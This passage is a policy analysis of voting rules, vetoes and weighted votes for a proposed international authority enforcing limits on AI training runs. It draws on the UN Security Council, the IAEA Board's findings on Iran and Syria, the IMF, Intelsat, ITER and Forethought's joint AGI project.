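In an AI authority, the threat of a veto could stop a case even earlier. A government that suspects a hidden training run may have to reveal intelligence sources to prove it. If it expects a veto, it has little reason to take that risk and may never ask for an inspection. The authority would then record few blocked inspections, and the veto would look harmless. Both detailed AI drafts reduce this problem a little by requiring an accuser to notify the director-general and the executive council of a concern before anyone votes. Publishing a list of these complaints would make it easier to see which cases went no further.

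### What the workarounds have changed

The oldest workaround is a 1950 General Assembly resolution called "Uniting for Peace". If a veto stops the Council from acting, nine of its members can send the matter to the Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. The referral counts as procedural, so nobody can veto it. The Assembly can also take up a matter on its own initiative. It can recommend collective measures, including force, by a two-thirds vote, but it can't compel anyone to carry them out.

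The Security Council has made eight such referrals, the latest within days of the Ukraine veto. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly deplored Russia's aggression, which the Council had been unable to do. The Assembly later recommended a register of the damage done to Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the war continued. The Assembly has recommended force through this procedure only once, during the Korean War, and scholars disagree about whether this added anything to what the Council had already decided.

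Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had a standing rule to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. It had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025. The rule doesn't oblige the vetoing government to explain itself, but every one has chosen to speak. There is little sign that the prospect of a debate deters vetoes. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, though there might have been even more without the rule.

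Voluntary pledges have achieved less. A declaration led by France and Mexico against vetoes in cases of mass atrocity has the support of 107 states, and a separate code of conduct has the support of 130. France backs both, Britain backs only the code, and the other three permanent members back neither. France and Britain have not cast a veto since 1989, so the only permanent members that have made these pledges are the two least likely to use a veto. Both texts concern genocide, crimes against humanity and similar atrocities, so they wouldn't obviously cover a secret training run.

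The more useful precedent came after Russia ended the Syria inquiry. In June 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let its staff assign blame for attacks in Syria, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). No government could veto the decision. Russia's UN ambassador had argued that only the Security Council could legitimately create such an inquiry. After the vote, the OPCW's staff formed a team to identify the perpetrators, according to its director-general (OPCW, 2025).

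This restored only the power to make findings. The OPCW could send its conclusions to the Security Council, but Russia could still veto any punishment there. The change also took seven months to arrange, longer than Scher and colleagues expect the American lead in AI to survive a pause, so an AI authority should have the power to make findings from the start.

### Whether the danger of war justifies the veto

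The best argument for the veto is that it keeps the UN from being drawn into a war with one of its strongest members. If nine governments could order military action against Russia or the United States, the other members would have to fight a nuclear power or ignore the order, and either choice might destroy the UN. With a veto, the Council fails to act, which is terrible for the victim but avoids a larger war. Security Council Report partly agrees, calling the veto a safety valve that lets the permanent members restrain each other, but it also blames careless use of the veto for enormous human suffering.

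Nobody can know how the past eighty years would have gone without a veto, but the argument that it helps prevent war between major powers is convincing for decisions to use force. An AI authority that could order an attack on a Chinese or American data center would risk the same kind of war. The argument is weaker for sanctions. In February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan announced sanctions on Russia without the Council's approval, and this didn't lead to a war between them and Russia. Sanctions that bound every country would put more pressure on the target, so they would carry a somewhat higher risk of war, but still far less than a military order would.

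The argument mostly fails for inspections and findings. The Syria inquiry and the North Korea panel could investigate and report, but they couldn't order anyone to fight. For 14 years, Russia had voted to keep the North Korea panel going. The General Assembly deplored Russia's aggression by name without drawing the UN into the war.

Findings could still lead to force, because once an official body has declared that a great power is secretly building superintelligence, other governments will feel pressure to act. A treaty can address this danger by requiring the great powers' consent only for the use of force, so that a finding never creates a duty to attack. Inspections of military sites could also expose secrets that an enemy would want. Limits on what inspectors may see or copy would address that risk better than a power to keep them out.

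Blocking an investigation can also make violence more likely, because governments that can't get an impartial answer may act on their own intelligence. In 2017 the United States attacked a Syrian air base before the inquiry had reported on Khan Shaykhun. Russia's ambassador complained that the Americans had decided too hastily that Syria was guilty. If they had, that was a reason to want a trusted investigation. The MIRI draft would let a state attack first and face review later, which makes it especially important that impartial inspections be easy to obtain.

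Other organizations make a similar distinction. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, notes that the strictest voting rules usually apply to money, security and amendments. An AI authority could reserve its strictest voting rule for decisions to use force and let an ordinary majority order inspections.

### Referring an AI violation to the Council

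Suppose the book's AI council, where the United States has no veto, finds that the United States allowed an illegal training run. If the authority then asks the Security Council for binding sanctions, the United States can veto them. This wouldn't breach the duty to abstain, which doesn't apply to sanctions because they fall under Chapter VII. A milder resolution under Chapter VI, asking the United States to admit inspectors, would in principle require it to abstain, but given the record since the 1950s, there is little reason to expect that it would.

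Nine Council members could refer the case to the General Assembly, which could recommend sanctions that each government would be free to ignore. Even without a referral, a veto would normally lead to an Assembly debate within ten working days, but a short training run could be over by then. A run lasting several months would leave time for political pressure, but there would still be no legal means of stopping it.

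The finding would still stand after a veto, however, and governments could cite it when imposing their own sanctions. Under Miotti's treaty, the Security Council would receive only a suspicion, and the United States could veto the investigation as well as the penalty, so there might be no finding to cite.

China and Russia could also veto enforcement against themselves, and any of the five permanent members could veto it to protect an ally. Referral to the Security Council would work best against a country with no veto and no ally willing to use one on its behalf. It could be especially valuable if that country had never joined the AI treaty, because the Council could bind it anyway. But referral would do little about the United States or China.

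The permanent members may not want the role. According to the Stimson Center, when the Council debated AI in September 2025, the United States rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", and Russia argued that Council work on AI would duplicate efforts elsewhere. A drafter would do better to keep inspections, findings and the treaty's own penalties within the authority, and to go to the Council only for measures that involve force or must bind non-members.

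## The IAEA Board model: majority votes without a veto

An AI authority that makes its own findings needs a body to vote on them. The usual model is the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* follows it. The Board found against Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025 even though Russia and China voted no both times. In the Security Council, either country could have vetoed those findings. But inspectors can't accuse Russia, China or the United States of building nuclear weapons illegally, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them have such weapons.

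### Who sits on the Board

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute sets out two ways for countries to join the 35-member Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight regions, and the Board designates the most advanced country in any region that has none of the ten. There are currently 13 designated members, who serve for one year and can be designated again. The General Conference, where every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22 for two years under regional quotas, such as five seats for Latin America and four for Africa. Those members can't be re-elected for the next term.

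The Statute doesn't reserve a seat for any country by name, so a great power could in principle lose its designated seat if its nuclear industry collapsed. The book's AI draft, by contrast, ties five seats to permanent membership of the Security Council.

Designated seats were unpopular from the start. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board's composition, describes how Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt thought that countries claiming to be advanced should prove it. The members never agreed on how to measure advancement. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power, research and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was sufficient. A later group of experts found fair support for a list of criteria but couldn't agree on how much weight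 each should have. The arrangement has probably lasted because the outgoing Board makes a judgment every year instead of applying a formula.

Changing the number of seats has been much harder. An amendment to the Statute needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, so no single member can veto it. The Conference approved an enlargement to 43 seats in 1999, but it is still not in force. It also requires 90 percent of those voting, in both the Board and the Conference, to approve a list that assigns every member to a region. If 150 countries vote in the Conference, 16 can block the list. Arab governments had sought safeguards of this kind because they didn't want Israel in the group for the Middle East and South Asia.

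### From an inspector's report to a finding

If IAEA inspectors conclude that a country isn't complying, they report to the director-general, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board decides whether a violation has occurred and, if it finds one, calls on the country to correct it at once. Under Article XII of the Statute, the Board also "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

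No government has to win a vote to start this process, but under the book's AI draft, China would need eight votes before inspectors could enter the suspected American data center. This comparison makes the IAEA look slightly stronger than it is, because it routinely inspects sites that governments have declared, and a hidden site is harder to reach.

The Board makes a finding by a majority of those "present and voting", so abstentions don't count. Its quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 24 of 35. Only the budget and any other matters the Board adds require a two-thirds majority. A member that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote, but a member accused of a violation keeps it.

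The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off IAEA assistance to a country and ask it to return materials it has received. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the country's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote. These measures might worry a country that depends on nuclear aid, but they would hardly trouble one with its own reactors, uranium and engineers. The Board depends on the Security Council for anything stronger.

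### Five votes on Iran and Syria

The Board prefers to act without a vote. Before its September 2005 vote on Iran, it had voted on only two issues in two decades, both concerning North Korea, according to Rediff's *India votes to refer Iran to UNSC* (2005). Since then, votes on serious accusations have become more common.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
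| September 2005 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Both abstained |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Both in favor |
| June 2011 | Find Syria in non-compliance and report it | 17 | 6 | 11 | Both against |
| June 2025 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Both against |
| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Both against |

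The 2005 resolution found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections. The Statute requires the Board to report a violation, but the resolution put off the report, as the British statement in Iran Watch's *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution* (2005) acknowledged. The delay gave diplomats a little over four months to win over Russia and China, which became easier when Iran resumed work on uranium enrichment.

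The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The procedure had worked as its designers intended, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

The Syrian case stalled much earlier. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, before refusing further access. In 2011 the IAEA's staff concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor, and the Board agreed. The Security Council discussed the case but took no action.

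The Syrian finding passed with 17 votes, which is less than half of the Board. If the Statute had required a majority of all 35 members, the finding would have failed by one vote. The book's draft AI treaty requires such a majority for inspections but leaves the rule for findings unclear. Many governments would rather abstain than offend a great power, so an AI treaty that counted abstentions as votes against a finding would give the accused a considerable advantage.

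The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Sending the finding to the Security Council required another resolution (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), which the Board didn't pass until 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months later.

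This time the wait didn't persuade Russia and China. They joined Iran in a statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter. Eight days after the vote, they vetoed an American proposal to renew the panel of experts monitoring the UN sanctions reimposed on Iran in 2025. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that eleven members voted for the proposal. The Council met to discuss the referral in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

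By late November 2026, inspectors still hadn't returned to the bombed sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Iran hasn't said what happened to the uranium. In September, Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle remained and that the IAEA had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

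The size of the majority seems to have had little effect on whether the Security Council acted. Reports that passed with 17 and 23 votes led to no action, while the one that Russia and China supported led to sanctions. Three reports are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect from the Council's voting rule. The Board could make a finding without the great powers' consent, but enforcing it required that consent.

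### Where the great powers are protected

The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because each had tested a weapon before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. The five promise to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but they may keep their weapons and build more. They accept inspections only under voluntary agreements, which leave out their military sites.

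If China suspected the United States of building new warheads, IAEA inspectors would have no right to enter the factory, and even if they got in, they would have no violation to report. The Board would therefore have nothing to vote on. If the Board did find against the United States on some other point, which is unlikely, it would report to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

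Copying only the Board's voting rules would leave out most of what makes the model acceptable to great powers. Forethought's survey finds that majority voting speeds up decisions but makes it harder to persuade states to join if they expect to be outvoted, and that security organizations are more likely than others to require unanimity. The IAEA looks like an exception, but a less encouraging explanation is that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were willing to accept majority voting because the votes would almost always concern other states.

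Even so, the Soviet Union worried about being outvoted. Mayhew describes its complaints in 1961 about an "automatic voting majority" of Western countries and their allies. It argued for a Board divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. The Soviet Union objected even though the IAEA had no power to take away its weapons, so an AI authority with power over American or Chinese training runs should expect stronger objections.

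### Exempting the existing AI developers

The closest AI equivalent of the NPT would ban training above 10^24 FLOP except in countries where a company had already passed that limit when the treaty was signed. The United States and China would be exempt, and probably a few others.

If India then secretly trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, inspectors could report it, a majority could find a violation, and India could lose access to chips. If an American company used a thousand times as much computation, there would be no violation to vote on. The United States and China couldn't block each other's training runs, and neither would need a veto to protect its own.

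The case for such an exemption is that it gets the leading countries to sign, and it leaves fewer places where a dangerous project could start. But it would permit what the ban is supposed to prevent. An extra warhead doesn't much change the position of a country that already has thousands, but a larger training run could produce abilities that no existing model has, and the exemption would allow the countries most able to carry one out to do so.

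Countries without the exemption might also refuse to join. In the IAEA negotiations, India's delegate warned that domination of the Board by a few industrial countries could create "in the atomic age a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. India later stayed out of the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. It might well object to a permanent American and Chinese right to train larger models for the same reason.

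A narrower exemption could let developers keep the models they already have while forbidding them to train larger ones. The two MIRI-style drafts do roughly this by limiting further training of models that predate the treaty. The leaders would keep their position but could not extend it. They would have to accept the same compulsory inspections as everyone else, though. If they could choose which data centers to open, as the nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer, a ban on new training would be very hard to enforce against them.

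### Seats for countries with the most computing power

Another option is to apply the same ban to everyone but give designated seats to the countries with the most computing power. This would protect them much less. Suppose an AI authority copied the IAEA's board, with 13 designated members and 22 elected ones. If all 35 voted on a motion against the United States, 18 votes would pass it. Even if all 13 designated members voted against the motion, they would need five elected members to join them to defeat it.

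With a quorum of 24, the board can't act if twelve members are absent, so twelve of the 13 designated members could prevent any vote by staying away. A boycott would take remarkable unity, since the United States and China would presumably both be among the 13. The tactic matters mainly for motions that threaten both countries, such as an order to lower the training threshold. A drafter could remove the problem by setting the quorum at 22 or fewer, so that the elected members could meet on their own.

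Computing power seems easier to measure than which countries are "most advanced" in nuclear technology, but countries would still have some of the same arguments. An American company may own chips in a data center in the Gulf and rent them to a customer in Europe. The treaty would have to specify which country those chips count toward. Ranking countries by their chips would also reward them for accumulating the hardware the authority is trying to control.

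Egypt's old demand for proof suggests a partial answer, which is to count only chips that a country has declared and opened to monitoring. Governments would then gain influence by disclosing their chips, and smuggled chips would not help them. The incentive would be weak for countries sure to get a seat anyway, such as the United States and China, but it might work better on countries near the bottom of the list.

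Countries that make essential equipment could claim seats too. In the 1950s Belgium argued that producers of uranium deserved places because without them "there would be no Agency". The Netherlands, home of ASML, could make the same argument about AI chips. So could Taiwan, home of TSMC, but China would object to treating Taiwan as a member state. The long dispute over where to place Israel shows how disagreement over one country's place can delay largely unrelated changes. It would be wise to let the board update its list of designated members each year without amending the treaty, as the IAEA's board does.

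### What an "IAEA for AI" would enforce

In 2023 academics, companies and political leaders began calling for an "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2024) concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that these calls came without a substantive proposal, and tries to supply one. Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It isn't a ban authority, because it would promote advanced AI as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. A body enforcing a ban would have less to offer countries in return for inspections, though it could still help them with permitted uses of AI.

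The agency would rely on a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, for most of its force. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system for regulating AI. Belfield compares the agreement to the NPT, which supports the IAEA, and notes that the international bodies for aviation and shipping have no comparable backing.

Withholding chips could be a much stronger penalty than withholding nuclear aid. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country that lost access to those companies would struggle to replace them. An AI board that could order a cutoff by majority vote could impose a serious penalty without depending on the Security Council, which the IAEA's Board has never been able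 to do.

But the penalty would work very unevenly. India imports its advanced chips and would feel the loss quickly. China has already lost legal access to many of the best chips because of American export controls, so it would have less to fear from a cutoff, though the promise of renewed access might be attractive. The United States is home to Nvidia and leads the export controls. A cutoff could hurt it only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and other allies stopped supplying American companies, which is hard to imagine while they depend on the United States for their defense.

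Belfield's plan doesn't address this problem. It also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project, whose last phase would be agreements with adversaries. The country with the most influence over the penalty would therefore also lead the most advanced work. That may be a reasonable way to spread safety standards, but it leaves a ban authority unable to enforce its rules against the United States.

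Belfield acknowledges another weakness in the plan, which assumes that advanced AI will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. The case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread their training over many sites. Either change would also help a country that had already lost its access to new chips, because it could do more with the ones it had.

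### Whether the IAEA has failed

Some critics reject the comparison because they think the IAEA has "already failed", a phrase Belfield quotes. Iran's case seems to support them. More than twenty years after the first finding against Iran, inspectors can't locate uranium that could be enough for several bombs. North Korea's case is worse. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and 2003, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

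Belfield replies that, by most assessments, the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments accepted more intrusive inspections over time. By Belfield's count, 92 percent of UN members had joined. Defenders can add that North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT without nuclear weapons and then built them. Nobody knows how many others would have built them without inspections, but in the 1960s many people expected far more nuclear powers than the nine that exist now.

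The critics and defenders are mostly talking about different jobs. The IAEA's inspectors found the uranium traces in Iran, and its Board voted on them despite opposition from two great powers. The failures came when a government refused to cooperate and the Security Council either couldn't agree on a response or agreed on one that didn't work. It seems unfair to blame the Board for not using powers it was never given, but an AI authority with the same powers would have the same problem.

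An AI authority modeled on the IAEA Board would also have less time to act. Iran's nuclear program has lasted for decades, and a bomb program leaves time for several rounds of reports, negotiations and sanctions. With 10,000 H100s, even a training run a hundred times over the limit would take about four months. In the recent Iranian case, the Board took more than three times as long just to send its finding to the Security Council.

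## Weighted voting: calculating who gains a veto

Each member of the IAEA's Board has one vote, so the United States has no more voting power than the smallest elected member. A great power that dislikes this could ask for extra votes instead of a veto. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually according to their wealth or contributions. A treaty can use it without mentioning a veto, but a member with enough votes to block a decision will have one anyway. Drafters can work out in advance which members would have one.

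### The blocking test

Suppose a decision needs at least a share q of all the votes, and one member holds a share w. If that member votes no and everyone else votes yes, the motion receives 1 − w. The member can therefore block it alone when:

1 − w < q

The test also works for a group of members, with w as their combined share.

The best-known example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, and major policy decisions need 85 percent. The other 190 members together have 83.51 percent, so they can't pass a major decision without American support. No other country has enough votes to block one alone. Most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan, need only half of the votes, so the United States can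 be outvoted on them.

The IMF requires different majorities for different penalties (IMF 2016). Expelling a member takes 85 percent of the vote, so the United States could block its own expulsion. Suspending a member's voting rights takes 70 percent, so the other members could in principle suspend American voting rights over American objections. An AI authority with the same voting weights could require 85 percent to raise a training threshold and 70 percent to find a member non-compliant. The United States could then stop the others from relaxing the ban, but it would need allies to block a finding against itself.

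A small change in the threshold can create or remove a veto. The World Bank's *United States* (2026) puts the American share of the votes at 16.96 percent in the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. The other members, with 83.04 percent, could amend the corporation's charter without American support if the threshold were 80 percent, but not if it were 85 percent. The U.S. Code's *Authority to agree to amendments to Articles of Agreement* (2026) allows the American representative to accept an increase in this threshold from 80 to 85 percent.

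The United States has followed the same approach elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how the United States let its voting shares fall while protecting its vetoes. The lower shares made room for new members and reduced US financial commitments. Kissack (2024) notes that the IMF's thresholds have changed over 70 years but the American veto has not. If a great power offers to give up votes in an AI authority, the other negotiators should check whether it also wants higher thresholds.

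The United States can also use its IMF veto to block changes to the voting weights. In 2010 the members agreed to shift votes toward emerging economies. Every country except the United States ratified the reform (Montanino, 2015, *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important*), but it could not take effect until Congress approved it in 2015. In 2019 the United States blocked another redistribution that most members supported (Bretton Woods Project, 2019, *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution*).

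China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, but its share of IMF votes has not kept up. The Congressional Research Service reports that frustration over this helped motivate China to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs 75 percent. The balance of power in AI could shift much faster than countries' shares of the world economy, so an AI authority would need a way to update its voting weights that the largest member couldn't block.

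### A council with three members

A hypothetical council has three members. A has 60 percent of the votes, B has 25 percent and C has 15 percent.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a motion alone | Who can block a motion alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | A | A |
| At least two-thirds | Nobody | A |
| At least 85 percent | Nobody | A and B |

If B accuses A of an illegal training run, A can defeat the motion under all three rules, because a member with 60 percent of the votes has a veto at any threshold above one half. If A accuses B, the outcome depends on the threshold. Under a simple majority, A alone can convict B. Under a two-thirds rule, A needs C's support, and at 85 percent B can block the finding. A higher threshold therefore protects B from A, whether or not B is guilty.

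C can't block anything alone, even at an 85 percent threshold, because A and B together have exactly 85 percent. If the treaty required "more than 85 percent" instead of "at least 85 percent", C would have a veto as well. At two-thirds, B and C could block a motion together, since A's 60 percent would not be enough.

To prevent any single member from blocking a decision, each member's share of the votes must be no larger than 1 − q, where q is the share needed to pass a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, the limit is one third. A drafter can meet this condition by lowering the threshold or capping the largest share.

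### Forethought's joint AI project

Forethought's joint project would build advanced AI itself, and its members would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless it approved them. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the two MIRI-style drafts, but this project would also have to decide what to do when a member broke the limit.

The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries that obeyed the project's rules, including non-members, would share 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

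Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them even if every other country objected. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could veto these, because the other countries have at most 48 percent of the votes. Forethought's draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could stop the project from punishing it.

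The founders' test gives the smaller founders some power. Two-thirds of nine is six, so any four founders can block a major decision. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, four of them could block a decision with 7.5 percent of the votes. They could prevent the United States from releasing a model or rewriting the treaty, but they couldn't force it to stop an illegal training run.

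Some important decisions might not count as major, because the draft's list omits approving a training run outside the project and changing the 10^27 limit. Unless a final treaty added them, the United States alone could probably approve an American company's run.

The draft treaty also leaves out the founders' test, which appears only in the main proposal. This omission would matter more if companies bought a lot of equity. If they bought the whole 23 percent, countries would hold the other 77 percent, and the American 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of the votes that could be cast. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could pass major decisions alone too. It would have the same share at the beginning, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent. Requiring two-thirds of all equity, voting or not, would avoid this, because the United States would then always need another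 14.7 percent of the equity from other countries.

Forethought would also restrain the United States by means other than votes. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers, half of which would be on American soil. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use a complete copy. If each leader could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand would have more power over the data centers than its votes suggest. *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of Forethought's proposal, concedes in its notes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

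China could join, but not as a founder. Even if it bought the entire 23 percent, the others would still have 77 percent and could pass any decision against it. Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, since the likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI without any international project. That is a fair argument for an alliance led by the United States, but it is much less persuasive for a ban that China has to obey, because China would be accepting enforcement while its main rival could always block action against itself.

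### Intelsat and ITER

Forethought's model was Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American share of the votes as 60.1 percent. New members could never receive more than a combined 17 percent, which kept the American share above half.

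Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. The United States could block any of them, but it still needed at least one European country to agree before it could pass them. For some, including budgets and satellite launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

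An AI authority could use a falling requirement of this kind to stop its members from delaying an inspection. It would need a much shorter period, though, because a large cluster can pass the training threshold in about a day.

In 1973 a new agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent. That would have been enough to block any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes, but a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors on the board supported it, whatever their shares. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking a motion. This clause is useful for an AI treaty because it lets a great power keep a large share of the votes without being able to block decisions alone.

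ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, has a membership closer to what a ban would need. China, Russia and the United States all belong, along with India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Votes reflect contributions, and Forethought's survey gives Europe about 45.6 percent and each of the other six about 9.1 percent. The six could outvote Europe under a simple majority, but Europe alone could block them under a two-thirds rule.

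The great powers gave up less at ITER than these numbers suggest. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires unanimity to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, admit members and adopt the weighted voting system itself. Members use weighted votes only for other matters, and only after trying to reach consensus. Europe, as the host, must also consent to decisions about safety and licensing. If an AI treaty copied that clause for data centers, each country would have a hidden veto over safety decisions in its own territory.

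### What the votes should depend on

The treaty must also specify how votes are allocated. The main options are by computing power, GDP, population or contributions to the authority.

| Basis for votes | Whom it favors | How a government could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The United States, China and countries that host large data centers | Buy or rent chips before the count |
| GDP | The United States and China | Push for the measure that suits it, or delay updates |
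| Population | India and China | Exaggerate its census, or win over populous allies with aid |
| Contributions | Rich governments that are willing to pay | Pay for extra votes, or overvalue equipment it provides |

Weighting votes by computing power would tie them to the activity that the authority would regulate, and would probably appeal most to the United States. A country with more than half of the members' chips could decide ordinary matters alone, and one with more than a third could block anything that needed two-thirds. But this weighting, like designated seats, would encourage governments to stockpile chips. The treaty could remove this incentive by fixing the weights at signature, but they would then go out of date, as the IMF's have.

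If votes were weighted by GDP and nearly every country joined, neither the United States nor China would have a third of the votes. Neither could block a decision requiring two-thirds, but each could block one requiring 85 percent. Their shares would rise if other countries stayed out. If the members produced only half of the world's output, China, with 17.7 percent of the world economy, would have 35.4 percent of the votes and a veto under the two-thirds rule. A drafter therefore has to apply the blocking test to the countries likely to join, and repeat it whenever a large member joins or leaves.

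GDP is also not a fully objective basis for votes, because each choice in the formula helps some countries and hurts others. The IMF's formula combines GDP at market exchange rates with GDP adjusted for local prices, and then adds measures of trade, economic variability and financial reserves. Intelsat had a similar problem when it used telephone traffic. It counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers as well as international ones, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

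Population is harder to manipulate, and weighting votes by it arguably best represents the people AI could harm. The United States would have about 4 percent of the votes, while India and China would each have more than a sixth, though neither could block a two-thirds decision alone. The United States seems unlikely to accept this for a body that could shut down American data centers.

Basing votes on financial contributions suits an organization whose members are investing in something, such as a reactor or a satellite system. It suits a ban less well, because inspections might cost little compared with what a government hoped to gain from an illegal project. That government could buy influence over the body judging its compliance quite cheaply. The treaty could limit this by specifying which payments earn votes. The IMF, for example, gives China no votes for the roughly $63 billion it has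 committed in supplementary funds.

Rufo Guerreschi's Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposes an assembly to draft a treaty for a new organization that would ban unsafe AI and develop advanced AI. Votes would initially depend on population and GDP, but GDP's influence would fall to zero as nearly all citizens of the member states became literate and gained internet access. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* cites two reasons for the initial weighting, the great differences in power between states and the three billion people who can't read or don't have internet access.

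Shifting voting weight from GDP to population would hardly affect China, which has about 17 percent of the world's people and 17.7 percent of its output. It would mainly move votes from the United States and Europe to India and Africa. Guerreschi's plan doesn't give exact weights or a formula for the transition, so nobody can yet calculate who would have a veto in the early years. Rich members would benefit from delaying the spread of literacy and internet access, or from disputing the statistics. A fixed timetable for reducing GDP's influence would be harder to manipulate.

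Under an unusual rule in the plan, the United States and China could each join at any time, but their participation would be suspended until both had joined. This would stop either from using the assembly against the other in its absence. The other members would presumably write many of the rules in the meantime, and either power could reject them by staying out.

### Double majorities

A double majority requires a motion to win two separate counts. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, uses one when members want to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, the change needs two-thirds of the countries voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it.

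In the original version of this rule, the second requirement was that the two-thirds include countries responsible for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could use either version for votes to lower a training threshold. If it required the support of countries with at least half of the computing power, a country with more than half would have a veto. If it counted votes by groups of countries instead, whether one country had a veto would depend on the size of the groups.

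Suppose the treaty put the United States and China in one group and all other members in another, and required a majority of each group. A majority of two is two, so each great power would have a veto. Adding Britain would change this. Any two of the three could then form a majority, and no country could block the decision alone. A drafter should therefore put at least three countries in every group, preferably ones that don't always vote together. (The International Seabed Authority's council has a more complicated version with four groups.)

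In the Council of the European Union, a proposal from the European Commission normally needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, or 15 of 27, and those states must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Countries with more than 35 percent of the population can block a proposal, but only if at least four vote against it, so the three largest can't do so by themselves. Decisions on security and tax still require unanimity.

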